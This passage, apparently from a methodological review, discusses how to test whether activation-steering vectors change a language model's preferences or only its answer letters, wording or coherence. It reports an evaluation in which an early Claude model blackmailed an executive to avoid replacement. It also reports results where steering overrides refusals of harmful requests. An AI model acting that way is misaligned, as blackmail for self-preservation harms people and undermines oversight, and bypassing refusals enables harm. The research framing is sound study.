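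Measured preferences have mostly failed to predict how well models perform tasks. None of the seven models that Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote reliably better when it preferred the outcome. On reading questions, two of five models did slightly better for preferred recipients, by less than one percentage point in the example given. On tasks with tools there was no detectable effect, but the test could have missed a modest one. The evidence supports using these measurements to predict some kinds of advice, but there is little evidence that models work harder for outcomes they prefer.

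## Does steering move the preference or only the way the model answers?

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector to a model's activations, and the model then chooses poetry tasks over programming tasks 80 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent. The vector may have made poetry more attractive to the model. It may also have made the model treat every task as if it were about poetry, made it more likely to answer "A" whichever task that label stood for, made words like "verse" more likely, or disrupted the model so much that it fell back on a habitual response. A different check tests for each of these alternatives.

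| The vector may | Check | Result if this is the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| encode topic and not value | Change what the model prefers with a prompt, but keep the tasks the same | The direction still ranks the tasks in the old order |
| favour an answer letter | Swap the labels and add the same vector | The effect changes sign |
| raise certain words | Have the model answer in invented words | The effect disappears |
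| only disturb the model | Add random vectors of the same length, and add the original vector in reverse | Random vectors have similar effects, and both signs push choices the same way |

If the vector changes how much the model values an option, the effect should follow that option through all of these changes.

### Swapping the labels under a fixed vector

Suppose a researcher wants a vector to favour option X, but it only adds 1 to the log-odds of answering A. The log-odds of choosing X then rise by 1 when X is labelled A and fall by 1 when the labels are swapped and X is labelled B. A vector that makes X itself more attractive raises them by 1 in both cases. If a vector does some of each, the two effects can be separated with the same arithmetic that separated content from position. Half the sum of the two changes is the content effect, and half their difference is the letter effect.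 For example, changes of +0.9 and −0.5 give a content effect of 0.2 and a letter effect of 0.7. The researcher has to use the same vector before and after the swap. A vector recomputed from examples with the new labels could favour the new letter, and the effect would then appear to follow the content.

Averaging the choice shares over both orders can make steering's effect on the answer letter look like a weaker preference. Suppose a model picks X 90 per cent of the time in either order, and a steering vector adds 3 to the log-odds of A. The model now picks X 99 per cent of the time when X is A and 31 per cent when X is B, which averages to 65 per cent. Adding 3 to the log-odds of B gives the same average. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that steering in either direction had weakened the model's preference for X.

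### A vector that followed the letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main data came from NormBank, a collection of behaviours that people have labelled taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. For instance, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef.

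They computed each vector by subtracting the average activations for one label from those for another, with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vector. The table shows how much the vector raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to that of the answer it should move away from. The first column of results is for the letters the two labels originally had, and the second is for their new letters. Both are averages over the models, after subtracting the average effect of five random vectors of the same length.

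| Meaning of A / B / C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended labels |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, so the 4.63 doesn't distinguish between them. Under every other assignment, the effect followed the letters more than the labels.

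The average of the last column also gives a rough estimate of the content effect. Across the six assignments, each label is paired with each letter equally often, so any fixed push towards a letter cancels out. The average is about 1.0, or 22 per cent of the original 4.63. This estimate assumes that the letter and content effects add together and that the content effect stays the same when the letters change.

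In this first test, A always came first on the page, so the effect could have followed the row rather than the letter. Gao and colleagues varied the meanings, the row order and the symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3) independently, in 108 combinations. The effect followed the symbol more than the row in all four models. It also followed the symbol more than the meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen the meaning had the larger effect (2.20, against 1.55 for the symbol). The vectors worked best with the letters they were derived from. For Mistral, the symbol effect fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits.

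Before steering, the models classified only 47 to 51 per cent of the examples correctly, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. This low accuracy could have made a content effect hard to see, but the pattern was the same on the 309 pairs that models got right under all six assignments.

The letter effect arose because Gao and colleagues read the activations just before the answer, after the model had seen the labelled options. Vectors taken from the end of the scenario, before the question and options, had almost no letter effect (a change in probability of 0.004, compared with 0.218 for vectors taken just before the answer). They also had almost no effect on the intended labels, so reading the activations earlier removed the artefact but did not produce a vector that worked.

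To find which part of the vector was responsible, Gao and colleagues calculated the directions in activation space that most change the relative scores of A, B and C. The part of the vector along those directions had 15.4 per cent of its squared length but produced 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. A vector of the same length built only from those directions had almost twice the original's letter effect. So a vector can produce the whole pattern without containing any information about social norms.

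Computing the vector under all six assignments and averaging the results worked better than removing that part. The averaged vector gained less under the original letters (1.26 instead of 4.62) but more when the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" (3.91 instead of 2.85). Only Mistral still followed the symbols slightly more than the labels. Gao and colleagues tested the new vector on the same six assignments they had used to build it, so its performance on other answer formats is less certain.

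Steering doesn't always follow the letters. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions that people have labelled bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the labels under all five new assignments of letters to labels. This may be because of the layer rather than the task. Gao and colleagues added the vector at an earlier layer in three of the four models for this experiment, and when they added NormBank vectors halfway through the network, those also followed labels slightly more than letters.

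A vector can pass the swap test without changing behaviour outside the multiple-choice format. Gao and colleagues also tested vectors from earlier research on two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector strongly raised the score of the refusing answer, and swapping the labels left the effect about the same size. Yet when the models wrote freely, judges found no increase in refusals (a change of −0.13 on a 0–10 scale, interval −0.54 to 0.18). A vector for sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of the truth, had no positive effect on the multiple-choice answers but raised sycophancy in free writing by 1.11.

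### What random directions can rule out

Adding any large vector to a model's activations may change its answers, so researchers compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.014, where 1 means they point the same way. A random vector therefore has almost no component along a direction for value or for the letter A. If the steering vector has a larger effect than random vectors, that rules out general disturbance, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. The effects on NormBank easily exceeded those of random vectors and still followed the letters.

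Random directions aren't always neutral. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters. They then steered the model with the probe's direction while it wrote 100 stories per condition. The table shows the change in the average share of these events, in percentage points.

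| Vector | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random | −6.6 | −7.8 |

Both intervals for the random vector exclude zero. A researcher who steered only away from social events, with no random control, would have attributed the whole 24.4-point fall to the probe's direction. The fall relative to the random vector is 17.8 points.

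Steering with both signs gives another estimate of the disturbance, because a change that is the same for both signs can't come from the direction's meaning. At strength 16, half the difference between the two effects is 20.7 points, and half their sum is −3.6 points. The direction therefore accounts for most of the change, and the rest is a small general fall in social events.

In a smaller pilot with Gemma 4 31B, the same calculation gives the opposite result. At strength 8, steering towards social events lowered their share by 11.7 points and steering away lowered it by 13.9. The part of the change that depends on the sign is about 1 point, and the part common to both signs is −12.8. In one condition 22 of 30 stories had degenerated, and in the other 29 of 30 had. At higher strengths none of the steered stories contained a recognisable event, and Jung and colleagues counted each as zero.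 Someone who had tested only the negative sign might have mistaken the drop for successful steering.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control. Its effect of −6.6 might be typical of random vectors, or this vector might happen to affect social events. Testing several random vectors would show how much their effects vary. If the steering vector were no different from a random one, it would have the largest effect of the set with probability 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of random vectors. That probability is 1/2 with one random vector, 1/6 with five and 1/20 with nineteen. Testing each random vector in both signs would also help separate the effect of its direction from the disturbance caused by adding a vector.

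Matching a random vector's length to the steering vector's may not be enough, because a model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Gao and colleagues also built random vectors from combinations of real activations and restricted some of them to the directions that affect the letters. The restricted vectors changed the answer probabilities almost as much overall as the corresponding part of the steering vector did. But they moved the target letter by only 0.009 on average, compared with 0.207 for that part of the steering vector, so a disturbance of about the same size along the directions that affect the letters did not reproduce the effect.

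### Topic or value in a study of Gemma

The text of an option can reveal its topic, which makes topic hard to separate from value. If a model likes mathematics, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its preferences without measuring what the model values. Researchers tried to separate the two in Gemma 3 27B and reported the work twice in 2026, first informally and then as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*.

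The first version used 10,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Gemma was given two tasks at a time and completed the one it chose, with about 15 comparisons per task. The fitted Thurstone utilities correlated at 0.94 with those from three repeat runs. Gemma strongly preferred mathematics and fiction, and avoided harmful requests.

The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from Gemma's activations when the task was presented alone, without a choice to make. On new tasks, the predictions correlated at 0.86 with utilities from a separate round of choices. The probe also correctly predicted which task Gemma chose in 77 per cent of pairs. Noise in the fitted utilities limited any predictor to about 87 per cent.

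To test whether the probe only recognised topics, the researchers trained it on eleven of twelve topics and tested it on the twelfth. The correlation was still 0.82. A probe can pass this test by detecting a feature that exists in every topic, such as how difficult or harmful a task is. The researchers therefore trained a second predictor on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. Its correlation on unseen topics was only 0.35.

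A reader objected that the embedding model, with 22 million parameters to Gemma's 27 billion, was too small for a fair comparison. The researchers agreed and tried the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It scored almost as well as the 0.63 reached by a probe on the version of Gemma not yet trained to follow instructions. The fair baseline was therefore much closer to the probe than the original baseline of 0.35. The later paper uses the larger embedding model throughout, and the probe still beats it, by a wider margin on unseen topics.

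A stronger test changes the preference and keeps the task the same. The researchers told Gemma, for example, that it loved or hated cheese, and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in how often Gemma chose each task. The two changes had a correlation of 0.95 for tasks on the topics in the prompts and 0.65 across all tasks. The correlation was still 0.86 when the topic was incidental to the task, as in a math problem about cheese.

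They also fitted new utilities under these prompts. The new utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the originals, yet the probe predicted them at 0.63 without retraining. In the subtlest version, two ten-sentence biographies differed in one sentence about an interest. The task matching that interest showed the largest change in probe score of the 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons, and the second largest in the other four.

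A probe that recognised only the topic of a task would fail these tests. But a prompt about hating cheese adds text as well as changing the preference, and a predictor might learn to combine that text with the topic. The later paper therefore runs its embedding baseline on the same conversations as the probe. The researchers gave Gemma 500 pairs of harmful and harmless replies and recorded the probe's score for each reply, first with Gemma in its default assistant role and then with it playing an evil character. The probe's score for the harmful reply minus its score for the harmless one rose from −4.52 to +1.15. For the embedding baseline, the difference rose from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

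This is good evidence that the probe detects more than content, but a change of sign isn't proof by itself, because the embedding baseline's scores for true and false statements also reversed when a prompt told the model to lie. The probe also predicts some characters' preferences poorly. In the first version, its predictions for a sadistic character correlated at −0.16 with that character's utilities. For the evil character in the later paper, the correlation was 0.24, which is better than assuming that the character shares the assistant's preferences (−0.15) but explains only about 6 per cent of the variance.

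### What steering added, and what it left unexplained

The researchers then added the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. In the first version, they used 300 pairs of tasks on which Gemma was fairly undecided. Steering shifted its choices by about 17 percentage points, while random directions shifted them by −0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The effect was real but small for a direction that predicted preferences so well.

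The later paper reports a much larger effect. Gemma chose the steered task about 1 per cent of the time when the negative vector was applied to it, and about 99 per cent of the time with the positive vector. The choice of layer probably explains part of the difference. The original probe came from layer 31, which was best for prediction, but in the later experiments steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. Those experiments used layer 23 and twice the strength.

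A preference for a letter or position can't explain the 99 per cent. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences* combines both orders of every pair, so Gemma must have chosen the steered task at least 98 per cent of the time in each order. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

It is less clear that the direction represents how much Gemma likes a task. One reader of the first version suggested that the direction might instead mark text as likely to appear in the answer. The researchers replied that the probe is applied to a single task, when the model has no choice to make. This is a reasonable answer for the probe's predictions, but during steering the prompt contains both tasks, and the vector could make one of them more prominent.

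Other results also fit a direction for "text I am ready to produce". The probe's scores separate true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. Steering along the same direction overrides refusals of harmful requests and makes the model less likely to raise ethical concerns. Either a general sense of what is good or a readiness to go along with whatever the text proposes could explain these results. Asking the model which task it would rather avoid would help distinguish these explanations. The model should name a task less often if the vector makes that task more attractive, and more often if the vector only makes it more prominent.

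In the first version, the probe also predicted preferences better on Gemma after it was trained to follow instructions than before. This could mean that the training gives a model valuations for a probe to read. The researchers acknowledged a more mundane explanation, that the training may only teach the model to gather information about a request at the point where the reply begins, which is where the probe reads activations. A reader proposed training probes on one model's activations to predict another model's preferences. If the activations contain the model's own valuations, they should predict its own preferences better than another model's.

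It is also unclear how general the result is. The probe predicted preferences better on Qwen 3.5 122B than on Gemma, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering Qwen produced no comparable swing. Several probes at right angles to one another can predict the same preferences, so the researchers don't claim to have found the only such direction. The experiments support the claim that this direction controls which task Gemma 3 27B picks, and that topic alone doesn't explain this effect.

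### When a vector changes the odds of certain words

Steering can also change behaviour by making particular words more likely. A model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final activation with a list of numbers for that word. If v is the steering vector, s its strength and u_t the list for word t, then adding the vector at the last layer changes the word's score by roughly

change in score of t = s · (v · u_t)

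A steering vector added at the final layer makes "Sure" more likely whatever the question if it happens to point towards the model's output vector for "Sure". At earlier layers, this alignment predicts the effect only roughly, because later layers transform the steering vector.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that this explains why emotional steering affects refusals. They used texts with emotion labels to derive one direction for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and one for arousal (how calm or excited it is). In their main experiments, which used Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused more often when steered towards calm and less often when steered towards excitement. Steering along nine random directions had little effect. The table gives results for harmful requests, with positive strengths meaning more arousal.

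| Steering strength | Probability that the reply starts with a refusal word | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

The two columns move together, but this doesn't show that the opening words cause the refusals. A model that had become more inclined to refuse for any reason would also start more replies with "I can't", because 77 per cent of refusals and no compliant replies opened that way.

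Sun and colleagues tested whether typical refusal and compliance words matter by freezing the scores of 21 of them at their values for the first position in the reply. Without steering, this lowered the refusal rate from 86.5 to 26.0 per cent, while freezing the scores of 21 random words changed nothing. With steering at −0.10, freezing the typical words' scores lowered the refusal rate from 90.0 to 44.0 per cent.

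These results show that refusals depend heavily on a few words, but they are weaker evidence that steering works through those words. Steering raised the refusal rate by 3.5 points when the scores were free to vary and by 18 points when they were frozen, so freezing the scores didn't remove its effect. If the frozen scores came from the steered run, they already included the vector's effect on the first word. Freezing them at their unsteered values would be a cleaner test. The control could also be stricter, since 21 words drawn at random will mostly be rare ones that a reply wouldn't use. Sun and colleagues don't claim that word odds are the only mechanism.

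The same problem could affect preference experiments. A vector derived from texts about enjoyable tasks might make "enjoy" and "love" more likely and so raise the model's written ratings of everything. To help with this problem, Gao and colleagues had models reply with invented words, such as "wug" and "dax", defined in the prompt. This is informative only if the models understand the code, so Gao and colleagues tested that first. The NormBank models passed, but the two Llama 2 models failed, and Gao and colleagues left those results out of their evidence.

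### Screening the vector and the answers first

If steering doesn't change a model's choices, the result is also ambiguous, because the vector may not work or the answers may have no room to change. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues checked for both problems before interpreting their results in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They steered three models with emotion vectors while the models answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's views on concrete policies with the parties' views.

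Qwen 2.5 7B gave fixed answers to 89 per cent of the questionnaire's statements and Gemma 2 9B to 95 per cent. Either position lock or firm opinions could cause this, but both leave few answers for steering to change. Only Mistral 7B both passed the test of the emotion vectors and gave answers that varied enough. Without this screening, emotion would have seemed to have no effect on the other two models' political answers.

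Steering Mistral toward positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and steering it toward negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. A ranking changes only when one party overtakes another, so individual answers can shift without changing it.

The shift in single answers might come from how the statements are worded. Positive emotion could make a model more likely to agree with any statement, and if agreement is more often the left-wing answer, the model would seem to move left. Rewriting each statement as its opposite would test this in the same way as swapping the letters. If the model's politics changed, it should disagree with the reversed statement, but if it only became more agreeable, it would agree with both versions.

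Hollbeck and colleagues also made a vector for the contrast between duty-based and consequence-based moral reasoning. On Mistral, it changed answers to moral dilemmas in the predicted direction but had no effect on either of two political tests. Because the vector had worked on the dilemmas, the lack of a political effect is evidence about whether moral reasoning affects the model's politics. On Gemma, the same kind of vector had no effect even on the dilemmas, so an unchanged political answer there would not be evidence either way.

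## How large and how consistent must a steering effect be?

A steering vector can affect the same option however that option is labeled or worded, but only trivially. It can also have a large average effect while moving many individual choices the wrong way. Researchers therefore need to measure how the effect changes with steering strength and how much it varies between items.

### Several strengths, in both directions

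If a direction makes an option more attractive, adding more of it should raise the option's share further, and subtracting it should lower the share. At small strengths, the change in log-odds should be roughly proportional to the strength. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports effects at seven strengths. The table shows two of its directions, labelled MM and LR.

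| Direction | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM | −0.23 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0 | +0.14 | +0.30 | +1.53 |
| LR | +0.37 | +0.23 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.13 |

The effect of MM rises at every step, though much faster on the positive side. LR raises the measure at both ends. Testing LR only at +2 would show a small positive effect, but the part of the effect that depends on the sign is −0.12 and the part common to both signs is +0.25.

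*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reduces such a curve to one number. It subtracts the score of the other answer from the score of the answer that shows the target behaviour, then averages the difference over the test questions at each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. It fits a straight line to these averages and uses the slope to measure how steerable the behaviour is. The slope uses all the data, but the curve should appear beside it. For LR, the slope is about −0.08, which does not show that the curve rises at both ends.

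Steering strengths also need a common unit. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) set one group of strengths for two models at twice the average length of each model's steering vectors. At layer 16, this gave 30 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4 for Llama 3.1 8B. A coefficient alone therefore means little, so researchers should report strength as a share of the activation's length.

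### Where the text stops being coherent

A model badly disrupted by steering may still pick a letter in a forced choice, so its answers can hide the disruption. To find the usable range of steering strengths, researchers have the model write freely at the same layer and strength and check whether the text still makes sense.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from personality traits to punctuation habits, at strengths from 1 to 20. Another model scored each reply. As strength increased, expression of the target behaviour typically rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead.

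Steering may reduce coherence less in larger models. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), automated steering lowered average coherence from 4.6 to 2.2 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 4.9 to 3.9 in a 70-billion-parameter one.

A high success rate means little when steering is too strong for the model's text to stay coherent. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 moved the answer scores for almost all of them, but the model's text was often incoherent or off-topic. If a preference shifts only at strengths like that, the simpler explanation is that steering disrupted the model.

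### Room for the answers to move

Steering, like position bias, changes a one-sided choice much less than a close one. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a share of 99 per cent only to 99.6, so a vector that favours X will seem to do nothing if the unsteered model already picks X nearly every time. The same is true of a vector that works against an option the model almost never picks.

Log-odds correct for this if researchers read them from the model's internal scores, but not if they estimate them from sampled answers that all favour X. One remedy is to steer mainly on pairs that are close to even, as the first version of the Gemma 3 27B study did, but the result then applies only to close choices. Researchers should also compare the shift with the model's usual utility gaps, because a shift of 0.2 in log-odds moves an even choice to 55 per cent and reverses only preferences with a gap below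 0.2.

### Choosing the strength on separate data

A result at a single strength is weak evidence because it can't show whether the effect reverses when the vector's sign is flipped, grows with the strength or appears only once the text becomes incoherent. It is weaker still if the researcher tried several strengths and reported only the largest effect. Suppose a vector does nothing and each measured effect has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The largest of ten independent measurements will average about 3 points. Neighbouring strengths tested on the same questions have similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

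Subbiah and colleagues ran this kind of search for each of 36 vectors, one per writing style. They tried five strengths at each of two layers, with five questions per combination, and kept the setting that expressed the style most strongly while scoring at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. Then they searched again in finer steps around that setting. They describe the resulting scores on this type of question as a best case.

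To avoid this problem, the researcher can split the items in two, pick the layer and strength on one half, and report the effect at those settings on the other half. The researcher can also use the coherence test to set the strength without looking at the choices, for example by taking the highest strength at which free text remains as coherent as it is without steering. The results should still include the full curve, so that readers can see whether the chosen point is typical.

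### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

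They then wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model compared every pair in both orders, making 4,032 comparisons. They used its answers to compute an Elo score for each activity, a rating from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

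Next, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured each emotion vector's activation on the words describing that activity. The "blissful" vector's activation correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74.

The steering test divided the activities into 32 to steer and 32 controls. It repeated all the comparisons while adding one vector at a time to the model's activations on the words of the steered activities, with the vector scaled to half the activations' average length. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of the shift correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation had predicted preference.

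That last figure is the strongest part of the evidence. A general disturbance would move the results for all 35 vectors in the same direction, but they rose or fell as the earlier correlations predicted. However, the 35 results aren't independent. One axis, roughly from unpleasant to pleasant, accounts for 26 per cent of the variance among the emotion vectors, so much of the pattern may come from that axis alone. The main text also gives preference results at only one strength, so it doesn't show whether half the strength would have half the effect.

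For other behaviours, the team did vary the steering strength, and one effect changed direction as the strength increased. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a test in which the model acts as an email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair instead, which gave up its leverage. Someone who saw only the blackmail rate at high strength could have concluded that anger has little effect. Researchers have to read the replies to find out why an effect changes direction.

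Researchers still dispute what the vectors represent. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't separate emotions from the situations that usually accompany them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that simple averages of word vectors reproduce much of the evidence that emotions can be read from the activations, but it doesn't address the steering results. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, accepts that such internal states affect behaviour but argues that current tests don't distinguish pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences or role-play. The claim that steering changed which activities the model picked doesn't depend on what the vectors represent.

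### What an Elo shift means

Most readers can't judge whether 212 points is a lot. On the usual chess scale, a lead of D points corresponds to a winning probability of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An activity that leads its rival by 100 points has a 64 per cent chance of being chosen over it. That chance is 76 per cent with a lead of 200 points and 91 per cent with a lead of 400. Each 100 points adds 0.58 to the log-odds. If an activity starts level with its rival and gains 212 points while the rival's score stays the same, its chance of being chosen rises from 50 to 77 per cent.

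But the rival's score may not stay the same. In the standard procedure, each comparison changes the two scores by

change = K · (result − expected result)

with opposite signs, so one option gains what the other loses. The average over all 64 activities then never changes. If 32 steered activities gain 212 points each, the 32 controls must lose 212 on average, and the gap between the groups grows by 424 points. An even choice would become 92 per cent instead of 77.

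The scores also depend on the constant K and on the number of updates. Suppose one option always beats another and both start with the same score. After ten updates, the gap is 131 points if K is 16 and 221 if K is 32. After a hundred updates with K at 32, it is more than 600. The data are the same in all three cases. The gap levels off only when results are mixed. If each result is recorded as a 76 per cent win, for example, it levels off at 200 points for either value of K.

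Probabilities avoid these problems. In the Anthropic design, 2,048 of the 4,032 questions pair a steered activity with a control. We can measure the size of the effect without any Elo constants by comparing how often the model picks the steered activity in those questions with and without the vector.

### The same experiment on a smaller model

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B with the same numbers of emotions, stories and activities. The original paper doesn't specify its Elo constants, so Hong used a K of 32 and up to ten passes through the data. The table converts each Elo shift to a probability, assuming that the two options were equally likely to be chosen before the shift and that the other option's score doesn't change.

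| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive vector | "blissful" | "content" |
| Its correlation with preference | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shift when steering with it | +212 Elo (50% to 77%) | −4.6 Elo (50% to 49.3%) |
| Correlation of "hostile" with preference | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Shift when steering with "hostile" | −303 Elo (50% to 15%) | +0.7 Elo (50% to 50.1%) |
| Correlation of shift with prediction, 35 vectors | 0.85 | −0.962 |

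The vectors predicted preferences about equally well in both models, but steering Llama barely changed its choices, and the small changes went the wrong way for 32 of the 35 vectors.

Hong nevertheless concludes that the causal structure is robust, because −0.962 is further from zero than 0.85. This is generous, because a correlation can be nearly perfect even when every shift is below one percentage point. Hong also steered with the 35 vectors whose activations correlated most strongly with preference, in either direction. This leaves out the middle of the range, so a small difference between the pleasant and unpleasant groups could produce most of the correlation. The effect is orderly but tiny, and its sign is the opposite of the one predicted.

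Hong says the Elo constants are probably the most important missing detail but doesn't vary them. The report instead attributes the small shifts to Llama's weaker preferences, which give a range of Elo scores 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. That difference can't explain a shift 46 times smaller, and weaker preferences should make choices easier to move.

Differences in procedure may explain more. Hong scored each comparison as a probability, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues describe recording the answer as A or B. Counting a narrow preference as a full win spreads out the Elo scores, which makes the constants matter much more. Hong also steered at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, while the original experiment steered across several middle layers. Rerunning the Llama experiment at those layers and reporting choice shares would show how much of the difference comes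 from the models.

Hong proposes another possible explanation for the reversed sign. Steering with a positive emotion may make helpful activities more attractive but harmful ones much less attractive, which lowers the average. An earlier run with fewer types of activity fits this explanation, because steering with "grateful" gave +0.5 points there and −4.5 on the full list. If Hong is right, the average describes neither group, and separate results for each type of activity would show what the vector does.

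### Items that move the wrong way

An average can hide reversals even within one type of item. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the target answer by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across items. If the shifts are normally distributed, the share that moves the wrong way is

Φ(−0.2 / 0.5) = Φ(−0.4) = 34 per cent

With a few hundred items, the average effect would be clearly different from zero, even though the vector would make the target answer less likely on a third of the items.

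*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls such items "anti-steerable" and reports their share for 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each set's vector came from 250 examples and was tested on 500 other questions in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on roughly a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between sets, and a vector with no consistent effect would produce 50 per cent.

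The thesis also compares seven ways of writing the training examples, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. None was clearly better, and between 29 and 43 per cent of questions moved the wrong way, depending on which was used. Better examples alone therefore seem unlikely to fix the problem.

These figures come from the model's internal scores, so they contain no sampling noise. Figures based on sampled answers do, and need correcting for it. With twenty answers per item before steering and twenty after, the standard error of a shift in log-odds is about 0.63 when the model is equally likely to choose either option. If every such item truly moved by +0.2, about 38 per cent would still appear to move the wrong way. Comparing two unsteered runs shows how much the items vary by chance.

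Some reversals may come from vectors that favour an answer letter. According to Bas and Novak, Tan and colleagues found that spurious biases contributed substantially to the effects on individual questions. Reporting the share of reversals separately for each letter would show whether letter bias is responsible.

Averages are also poor summaries when steering works fully on some replies and not at all on others. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, scores for the target behaviour clustered at 1 (no effect) and 5 (full effect), so an average of 3 could describe almost none of the replies. A histogram of the shifts shows both this clustering and the reversals.

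### Can the vector's geometry predict the result?

It would save work if researchers could tell from the activations which vectors will be reliable. The thesis found one such sign besides the consistent directions of the training examples. It projected the examples onto the steering direction and measured how far apart the positive and negative ones lay:

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(average of the two variances)

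Sets with a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer reversals.

Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between the separation of positive and negative examples and the average expression of the behaviour under steering was −0.045 (p = 0.756). The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

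The two studies measured different things. The d′ statistic divides the distance between the groups by their spread, whereas Bas and Novak used the raw distance. Bas and Novak also scored how much of a behaviour appeared in free writing, not how much steering had changed it, so a behaviour the model often shows anyway would score high even if the vector had no effect. Separation may help choose which vectors to test first, but it can't replace a test on new items.

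### Other tasks and combined vectors

An effect on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their 36 style vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then applied them while the models wrote summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person and adding headers transferred poorly in both models, but the tweet style became stronger.

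Part of the decline may be an artefact. The researchers chose each vector's best setting on the short questions, so some drop on any new test was likely. They also used a different scoring model and scale for the new tasks.

Vectors can also interfere with each other. When Subbiah and colleagues added two style vectors at once, average expression of the styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with each vector alone, depending on the model and the method of combining them. The methods that kept the text most coherent often did so by weakening the styles. For Qwen, one method reached a coherence of 97 but an average expression of only 36.5. With four vectors, most methods produced little or no sign of the intended styles. Researchers who steer a preference and something else together can't assume that the combined effect will equal the sum of the separate ones.

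### Testing many directions

If a researcher tests 20 directions that do nothing, each at the 5 per cent significance level, on average one will appear to work. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Trying each direction at five strengths and two layers gives 200 tests and, on average, ten false positives.

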